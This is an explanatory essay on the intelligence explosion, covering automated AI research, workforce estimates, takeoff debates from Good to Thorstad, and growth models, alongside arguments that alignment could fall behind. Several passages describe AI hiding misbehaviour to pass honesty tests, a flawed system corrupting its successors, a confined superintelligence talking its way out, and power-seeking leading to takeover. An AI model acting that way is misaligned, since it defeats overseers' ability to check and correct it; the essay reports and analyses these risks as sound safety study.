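# The intelligence explosion and whether alignment can keep pace with it

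## What an intelligence explosion is and why alignment might fall behind

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that could follow once AI systems take over the research and development (R&D) that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, and for half a century mostly futurists used it. Now the companies that build AI discuss it too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less, which does not require infinite growth. Its co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

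The acceleration comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly. It covers cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops that only raise the speed of progress by some multiple or soon stop. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, though an intelligence explosion has not.

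Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some researchers fear that it would fall behind during an intelligence explosion. That fear rests on its own premises, separate from those behind the argument that an explosion could happen. Both arguments are easier to follow if you know how a company builds an AI model.

### How a company makes an AI model

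Today's leading AI systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write text and computer code. Researchers begin work on a new model with ideas for improving it, such as a different internal structure or a cheaper training method that might do as well as the current one. They typically test an idea by training smaller models with and without the change and comparing them. This exploratory work takes most of the computing power, or compute, that a company uses for research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models.

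In a final training run, the company combines the changes that worked into one large model. The run occupies a great many chips and can last three months or more. The model first learns to predict text, word by word. It then practises on problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check each attempt, and learns from which attempts succeed. Engineers monitor the run throughout because hardware breaks and training can go wrong. After testing, the company deploys the model, usually to its own staff before customers. Running a finished model is called inference. It also needs chips, and any workforce of AI researchers would run on them.

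### Which steps AI systems now perform

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), whose title refers to a US database of occupations, breaks this work down more finely. It lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze, and communicate. Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. It acknowledges that these ratings are subjective.

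AI has taken on more of the building than of any other part of AI development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. AI systems also help keep training runs going. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix.

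OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and run code as they go, under Epoch AI's headings. Output grew under every heading between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. Over the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

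AI's record with research ideas is more mixed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Another team built an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Anthropic judges that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing what to aim for. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

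*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes giving a publicly available AI system a single instruction, to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. The system did so without further help, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several. The resulting model was poor, as one would expect given how little compute an ordinary user gets. The trial is evidence that AI can carry out the steps of training a model and testing improvements in sequence, but Conitzer does not claim that it settles whether AI can find ideas that people would have missed.

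### The loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the mechanism as a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI R&D, they expand the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that expand it further.

The expansion can come from improvements in efficiency or in capability. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates the two. With an efficiency improvement, a new system does what an old one did on less compute, so the same chips can run more copies. With a capability improvement, each copy can do things that earlier ones could not, or do them better. The two overlap in practice, since a company that learns to train models with less compute can use what it saves to train a larger and more capable one. The distinction still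 affects whether "intelligence explosion" is the right term. Ord points out that many of the mathematical models in this field let only efficiency grow, so they describe what he calls a labour explosion, in which the number of equally able AI researchers rises rapidly.

Feedback loops of this kind are old. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design tools, which help engineers design better chips. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion would differ in how much of the work AI does. If AI handles a growing share of research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. They estimate that if AI research were fully automated, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply its workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

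AI could speed up its own development by improving software or hardware. Software here means everything apart from the chips, including algorithms, training data, code, and the way a company organises its research. A company can use a software improvement almost at once, but a better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and construction, which usually take years. Most recent work therefore focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly constant and all the acceleration comes from software. Forethought treats the fixed stock as a simplification, since companies will keep buying chips, which would make an explosion more likely than software improvements alone suggest. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips or the compute used in a training run, and these measures would soon be out of date if abilities grew quickly on the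 same chips.

### How large the AI workforce could be

Chan and colleagues put a rough number on the first part of the loop. Language models produce text in tokens, small chunks that are often a word or part of a word. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. To find out how many tokens make up a day of research, the authors turned to a benchmark of AI R&D tasks on which models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives

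10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher's day is very uncertain, so the authors let it vary tenfold in either direction, from 5 × 10⁴ to 5 × 10⁶. That gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation assumes that expert-level AI researchers, when they exist, will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. If a day's work took ten times as much compute, the workforce would be ten times smaller. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's inference capacity, which today mostly serves customers. The result applies to future systems, since current models cannot do everything an expert researcher does.

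The method comes from Epoch AI, which in October 2025 estimated 7 million "digital workers" for a company like OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The group combined two ways of converting tokens into working days. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and gives about 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, and gives between 2.4 and 24 million. An older approach, which divides a company's compute by an estimate of the computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. These figures date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year.

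The estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, but all are far above the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. Estimating what so many researchers could achieve together is harder than estimating how many there could be.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument has five premises.

1. AI systems can do nearly all AI R&D. That has to include most of what people now keep for themselves, such as choosing problems and recognising when an approach is a dead end. A few tasks that only people could do might otherwise set the pace for everything else. Computer scientists know this effect as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already met a case of it: AI writes code so fast that human review of the code has become a bottleneck.

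2. The gains outrun diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and a larger workforce duplicates more of its own effort. For progress to speed up, better AI must add research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists express this balance as a number, r, and under full automation progress accelerates when r is above 1.

3. Compute does not bind. Researchers find out what works by running experiments, and in the software loop the chips for those experiments do not multiply along with the researchers. A workforce of millions would have to learn more from each experiment, make experiments cheaper, or find improvements that need none.

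4. Each round of improvement can be quick. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If every trip included a new three-month training run, the loop could turn only about four times a year, however large the gain each time. Developers would need shorter runs, or ways to improve an existing model without starting again.

5. The gains carry over to general ability. AI R&D is digital work with fast feedback and many clear measures of success. Biology depends more on slow and costly experiments in the physical world. A loop that made AI superb at AI research and only somewhat better at everything else would matter much less, so the premise is that better AI researchers also produce AI that is better across the board.

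If all five hold, a company could go from AI that matches its researchers to AI that far surpasses them within months, using roughly the chips it already has.

### The argument that alignment would fall behind

Alignment research is also R&D, so the same AI workforce could speed it up. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher, but warns in the same document that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Four premises underlie that worry.

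1. There would be less calendar time. Some of what keeps AI safe takes weeks or years whatever the state of technology: a company's deliberations, the passing of a law, society's slow discovery of what a new system does. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk relative to those that reduce it. Larger jumps between one model and the next would also remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of systems of middling power.

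2. Fewer people would understand the work. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, while the AI systems produce more code and more decisions for them to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* has a term for the result, the oversight gap: the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. Keeping a person in charge of approvals may not close it. Conitzer gives the example of a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk, and doubts that the judge would often overrule it. People would find it harder still to overrule a superhuman AI system that argued for the safety of its successor.

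3. Alignment results are harder to check than capability gains. If an AI system claims to have made some training code run faster, anyone can time the code. If it claims to have made a model more honest, a good test score could mean that the model is more honest or that it has become better at hiding its misbehaviour. A workforce that learns from measurable success would then make faster progress on capabilities.

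4. A flawed system could shape its successors. This might happen on purpose, since one unaligned system that did the research could corrupt every system after it. It could also happen without any intent. Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as they build the next ones, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control.

Together these premises lead to the conclusion that the most capable systems would arrive before anyone could show that they were safe to use.

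Either argument can be wrong even if the other is right. If compute does limit progress, and automation only doubles the speed of AI development, there would be no explosion. But researchers could still lose track of the work, alignment would be as hard to check as before, and a flawed model could still help train the next one. Researchers would also still have less calendar time for alignment, though the loss would be smaller. If instead all five premises of the first argument hold, but AI systems turn out to be as good at alignment research as at everything else and people can verify their results, the explosion would happen and alignment would keep up. Anthropic considers this outcome possible, and counts what would happen to alignment under full recursive self-improvement among the things it is least certain about.

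## 1965 to 2018: the original argument and the dispute over fast and slow takeoff

Both arguments go back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In a 1959 report, excerpted in Stafforini's collection of quotations, Good imagined that an "explosion" would occur once a machine could design an even better one. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He developed the idea in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note by him reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, and published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

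Much of the later dispute concerned the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasted days, people would need to have solved alignment beforehand, whereas over years they could study weaker systems, correct their mistakes and perhaps get those systems to help.

### What Good's inference leaves out

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

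By definition, the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any human. But the explosion depends on how much better the next machine would be, which the definition does not settle. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of Good's argument, gives an example of how the sequence could stall. Suppose that a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … gives a total gain that never reaches 22%. Each machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but there is no explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of Good in economic terms, arguing that an explosion may not follow if returns diminish or if some input becomes a bottleneck.

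In his most famous line, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an article in Gizmodo, people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. Later writers took up the condition's circularity. People would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it, so it would already have to be cooperative.

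### How doublings could add up to infinity

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put numbers on the feedback loop. Chalmers quotes a shorter version of the argument, written in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems as able as those researchers do the work, a computer that runs twice as fast gets through two years of work in one. The next doubling takes half a year, the one after that a quarter, and

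2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

An unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years.

The infinite result comes from the assumption that every doubling needs the same two years of work, no matter how many came before. If later doublings are harder, the outcome depends on how quickly the difficulty grows:

| Work needed for each doubling | Calendar years for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
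| Always 2 years | 2, 1, 0.5, … | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| Grows 1.5 times each round | 2, 1.5, 1.125, … | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Doubles each round | 2, 2, 2, … | Steady exponential growth |
| Triples each round | 2, 3, 4.5, … | Growth slows down |

Progress speeds up only if the work per doubling grows more slowly than the speed of the workers. The series also treats all of the work as thinking, which goes faster on a faster computer, but waiting for a factory would take just as long. Ord later showed that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

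Solomonoff's own model tracks a growing research community. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*,

where *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, money buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set *A* at about 0.173 so that a community of the original size would double computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace he saw around him. Together the equations give

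d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2.

Because of the squared term, a large community that doubles in size grows about four times as fast. Its size becomes infinite after about four and a half years if *R* is 1, about 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and about 21 years if *R* is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes this take less than five times as long.

He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. From then on, in his model, spending $10 million a year would lead to the infinite point in about 11 years. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, noting that infinities in science usually mark where the equations break down. He named the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing as the critical assumption.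 That fall had so far depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. But he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the Vanderbilt University philosopher Thorstad (2024), gives a good reason to distrust such curves. World population grew faster than exponentially for part of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model that extended the trend predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Such a curve can fit the past well and still fail to predict how long the acceleration will last.

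Solomonoff's concern about safety was the pace of change. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear bombs and computers all arriving in a single year. His remedy was to use the machines themselves, which could explain each new technology in terms people understand. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology that could not be explained this way. The machines could also predict the social effects of a decision, though he warned that a badly framed question would get a biased answer. This is an early version of the idea that AI should help people keep up with AI, and it assumes that the machines would answer honestly.

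### One machine or a whole economy

The best-known exchange on takeoff was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, on a blog in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, later published it as a book with a transcript of their 2011 live debate.

Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI to earlier jumps in the growth rate of the human economy, such as those at the start of farming and industry. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected that grouping farming, industry and self-improving AI together almost settled the argument by itself. He wanted to start from how AI would cause growth, a mechanism he thought had no precedent.

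He distinguishes between what a process improves and the process itself. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not improve natural selection. Human brains produced science, and each discovery makes others possible, but the brain has stayed much the same since the invention of agriculture. The few changes that did improve the process, such as sexual reproduction and the scientific method, sped up everything that followed. An AI that could redesign itself would make such changes all the time.

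In *Hard Takeoff*, another of his posts from 2008, Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond so that it compounds, instead of collecting a constant income. When a system's output feeds back into its own ability, he argued, it should either peter out quickly or go "FOOM", his word for an extremely rapid takeoff. A soft takeoff, slow enough for people to follow, would need diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

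Self-improvement had already petered out in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko discovered useful rules of thumb in several fields, but Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Lenat had not got it to find good ones for improving itself. Yudkowsky also used Eurisko as an example of petering out. Nobody had an example of FOOM, so he looked to evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, but only humans build technology, which he said "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold beyond which a mind becomes far more powerful. He also thought that computers had become much faster than anyone knew how to exploit, so whoever found the right design could make a sudden jump.

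One of the readers who commented on the post replied that growth rates can take any value and that there is no line between fast and slow. Some arithmetic supports the reader. Ord's general equation for these models can be written as

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *A* is AI capability. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1 it keeps slowing in percentage terms, and above 1 it reaches infinity in finite time. In that sense the keyhole is real. But suppose that capability starts out growing at a rate that would double it in four years. A thousandfold increase then takes about 57 years if *p* is 0.9, 40 years if it is 1, and 29 years if it is 1.1. The three curves have very different endings but are not far apart over the range that would matter first. With *p* at 2, the same increase takes less than six years. So a FOOM within days needs much more than a value of *p* above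 1: it needs strong feedback and a very fast start. Yudkowsky did not think that equations could predict the path, because real progress would include sudden insights and bottlenecks. His case was that people are used to a narrow band of speeds and that an AI would probably fall far outside it.

He returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that MIRI included in the book. According to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the report's central idea is the return on cognitive investment, and an explosion occurs when putting thought into improving thought makes those returns accelerate. Yudkowsky devotes much of the report to looking for evidence on these returns in human evolution. If steady selection pressure kept producing better brains, as the record seemed to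 him to show, then improvements in intelligence did not become drastically harder to find. This evidence is indirect at best, because evolution and an AI company search for improvements in very different ways, and brain size is only a rough measure of what a brain can do.

Hanson's main objection was to the idea that an explosion would be local. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he rejected, in which a small team and a single AI system, with resources that are "tiny on a global scale", find one big innovation in software architecture and race ahead. Hanson thought that progress rarely works like this, and that most of it comes from many small improvements that different firms make, sell and copy, so each firm depends on the rest of the economy and cannot easily outgrow it. When Yudkowsky complained about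 his categories, Hanson answered that they came from the literature on economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson expected people to learn to copy human minds onto computers, where cheap duplicates would transform the labour market and the economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the possibility that an AI could improve itself enough to take over the world within weeks or even hours.

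Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the present industry very well. The leading AI systems were built by companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, not by a small team with one clever idea or by copying brains. A handful of firms now do most of the frontier work, so the industry is more concentrated than Hanson expected and much less concentrated than Yudkowsky expected. Some of those firms now explicitly aim for the feedback Yudkowsky described, in which AI improves the process that makes AI.

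The two also drew different conclusions about safety. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work out in advance how to build what he called friendly AI, because there might be no second attempt. Ideally they would have a proof that the system and all its successors would keep their benign values. Hanson thought it mattered more that AI systems obey the law than that they share human values, which makes sense if many of them take part in a common economy. Chalmers replied that a far more powerful AI with different values would have little reason to obey human laws.

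### Chalmers's premises and Bostrom's formula

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He calls AI of at least human level simply AI, AI that surpasses the most intelligent human AI+, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse AI++. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
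3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so the conclusion is far weaker than Yudkowsky's.

The step from AI to AI+ assumes that people reach AI by a method they can extend. Programmers can usually improve a program, and a learning algorithm can learn for longer. Copying a human brain can't be extended in the same way, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's, and it depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. If the thesis holds, a 10% improvement leads to another of at least 10%, and the gains compound.

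Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seemed to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to invent a computer. Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers himself had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, and was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

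A part of his analysis that has lasted better is that the argument requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and others that people care about. Intelligence doesn't have to be a single quantity. An explosion in programming ability might also raise scientific ability while wisdom lags. The premise that gains in AI research carry over to general ability is a version of the same point.

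Chalmers thought that a powerful system with the wrong values would bring disaster, and that even values that merely left people out could be enough. He advised getting the values right first. He also proposed slowing development by making the first advanced systems unwilling to create successors, so that researchers could learn from each generation before permitting the next. He suggested confining early systems to simulated worlds, but conceded that a superintelligent system could almost certainly talk its way out, so confinement would be useful only in the early stages.

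Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its most quoted formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. The formula is close to a definition, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about the two quantities.

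Bostrom assumed that optimization power would rise with the system's intelligence *I*, as the AI took over its own design, and that recalcitrance would fall as 1/*I*. Thorstad reports the result: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows about a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18. The figures match the equation

d*I*/d*t* = *a*(1 + *I*) × *I*,

in which people and the AI contribute equally at the start, when *I* is 1, and *a* is the rate that corresponds to an 18-month doubling time. The final *I* is the effect of falling recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed at its starting level instead, that factor would disappear and a thousandfold increase would take more than 13 years. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, it would take over 2,000 years. All three versions start at the same speed.

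Bostrom used the history of computing to support his claim that recalcitrance would fall. He supposed that computing systems had doubled in capacity about every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that each doubling was as easy as the last even though it was twice as large. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since economists estimate that the research needed to keep chips improving on schedule rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also objects to treating growth in capacity as equal growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. On this evidence recalcitrance was rising, and Bostrom's formula would then give no explosion.

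Bostrom thought takeoff would probably last between minutes and a few years. A single project could then get so far ahead that its AI would determine everyone's future. Since an intelligent system could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it reasons to acquire power, its designers would have to solve the control problem before takeoff began.

### Chollet's objection from environment and science

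The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, rejected the whole idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as on a brain or program, and that most of what makes a modern person capable lies outside the brain, in language, tools and books. Exceptionally high intelligence does not usually lead to exceptional achievement, which suggested to him that circumstances limit what people achieve. He expected that an AI with a better "brain" would soon meet similar limits.

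He added that science is already a self-improving system. Its discoveries produce better instruments and computers, which help scientists discover more. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in his judgement progress has been roughly linear, and physics did not advance more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Each new finding is harder to reach, and researchers in a larger community spend more of their effort keeping up with each other's work.

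Yudkowsky had addressed part of this in the 2008 debate, arguing that people overlook what the brain contributes because it is always in the background. He suggested that anyone who doubts this should try teaching chimpanzees to test ideas by experiment. Chimpanzees can live among people, tools and books without becoming scientists. So environment may limit what a given mind achieves, but some differences between minds matter a great deal even in the same environment.

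The observation about science is harder to answer, though it is less decisive than it looks. Chollet measured progress by judging how important discoveries were, but the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially over the same period. More importantly, scientists' discoveries did not directly increase the number of scientists, whereas a cheaper or better AI model immediately adds to the workforce that builds the next one. Chollet's evidence shows that diminishing returns can offset exponential growth in research effort, but not that they would offset even faster growth.

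### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

By 2018 many people who worried about AI doubted that it would arrive in a single leap. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made their view testable in principle by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

Even a slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, would be fast by historical standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. Someone who expects the economy to double in four years, then in one, then in a few months expects both a slow takeoff in this sense and an intelligence explosion. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* instead defines a soft takeoff as one in which an AI improves itself over years or decades.

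His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with a somewhat smaller effect. Many firms would be looking for such systems and would use them as soon as they were profitable. A sudden jump would require the last improvement to matter far more than all the earlier ones, or everyone else to have missed something valuable. He answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting our ancestors for their ability to build technology, so that ability could appear abruptly once other changes made it possible. AI companies, he argued, work directly towards useful abilities, so they should reach the intermediate stages first.

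The definition made the disagreement more precise, but it measures economic output rather than AI capabilities. If companies used their best systems mainly for AI research, or if law and habit kept those systems out of most workplaces, AI capabilities could rise very quickly before output had doubled over any four years. Takeoff would then count as fast by Christiano's test even if developers had watched it happen step by step. The result would also come late, since nobody can be sure that output has doubled over four years until the four years are nearly over.

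Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why takeoff speed matters for safety. In a gradual takeoff, people would have time to test AI systems slightly below human level, see how they behave and involve governments, so they would not have to get everything right in advance. But competition among companies and states would shape the outcome, and no single actor could control it. A fast takeoff would give little warning, so people would have to prepare beforehand. Under Christiano's view, weaker AI systems could also help align stronger ones, but only if the weaker systems arrive early enough, are good enough at alignment research, and can be trusted.

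### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad's critique of Chalmers and Bostrom is part of a more general argument. He is willing to grant that machines could approach human intelligence, and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that claims of sustained, accelerating growth are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. Diminishing returns come from the problems themselves, so they would slow AI researchers as well as human ones, and a single bottleneck could hold back the whole process. Energy, money and the laws of physics impose further limits, as they have on the shrinking of transistors.

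His last objection is that performance grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains. This objection is weaker than the rest because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already noted that choosing a different measure of intelligence can make an explosion appear or disappear. The useful comparison is between an AI's gain in ability and its gain in research output, and chess ratings do not provide it.

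Thorstad also rejects a stronger hypothesis than the one many people now discuss. His version requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An acceleration that compressed several years of progress into a few months and then hit a bottleneck would not meet that definition, but it could still leave alignment research behind. His arguments about diminishing returns and bottlenecks also apply to this shorter acceleration, but less strongly, because he accepts that these obstacles might not threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

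Thorstad, who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, argues that without one it is harder to show that one AI system could come to dominate the world before rivals and governments reacted, or that less powerful systems could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He adds that urgent safety work is also harder to justify, because methods for today's AI might not suit later systems, and future generations would be richer and better informed. This case against urgency holds only while advanced AI is far off, so it does not apply to a company that expects to hand its research over to the systems it is already building.

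Thorstad also acknowledges that several defenders of explosive growth build diminishing returns into their models, so the dispute is over how strongly returns diminish. Researchers remained divided. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The sample was small and partly selected for an interest in the subject, since Field and colleagues had invited 182 people and recruited some of them through their published work on self-improvement.

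## 2020 to 2025: do new ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers?

Economists have tried to measure how strongly returns to research diminish. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, meaning the growth each produces. In the industries, products and firms they studied, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold increase in research since the early 1970s comes from one of their examples, computer chips.

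The eighteenfold increase is only about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, in the way that more efficient AI would add AI researchers, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the amount of work. So ideas can get harder to find every year without stopping the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on the ratio between the two growth rates, which several researchers have tried to estimate for AI software.

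### The growth equation

Most of them used an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>.

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work a model does with a given amount of compute, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers get in each other's way, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some duplicate work or wait for others.

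The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, or the fishing-out effect. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate of *A* = *E*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>β</sup>.

If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve. With any β above 0, growth keeps slowing unless the number of researchers rises. Ord explains that Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to a growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

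For growth to stay steady, *E*<sup>λ</sup> has to rise as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>. This happens when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Anyone with past data on both can therefore estimate *r* before AI does any of the research.

The chip figures above imply an *r* of about 5. Forethought quotes earlier estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, but thinks they may be somewhat too high. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which buys equipment as well as labour. An *r* for labour alone would be lower.

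Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *k*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>,

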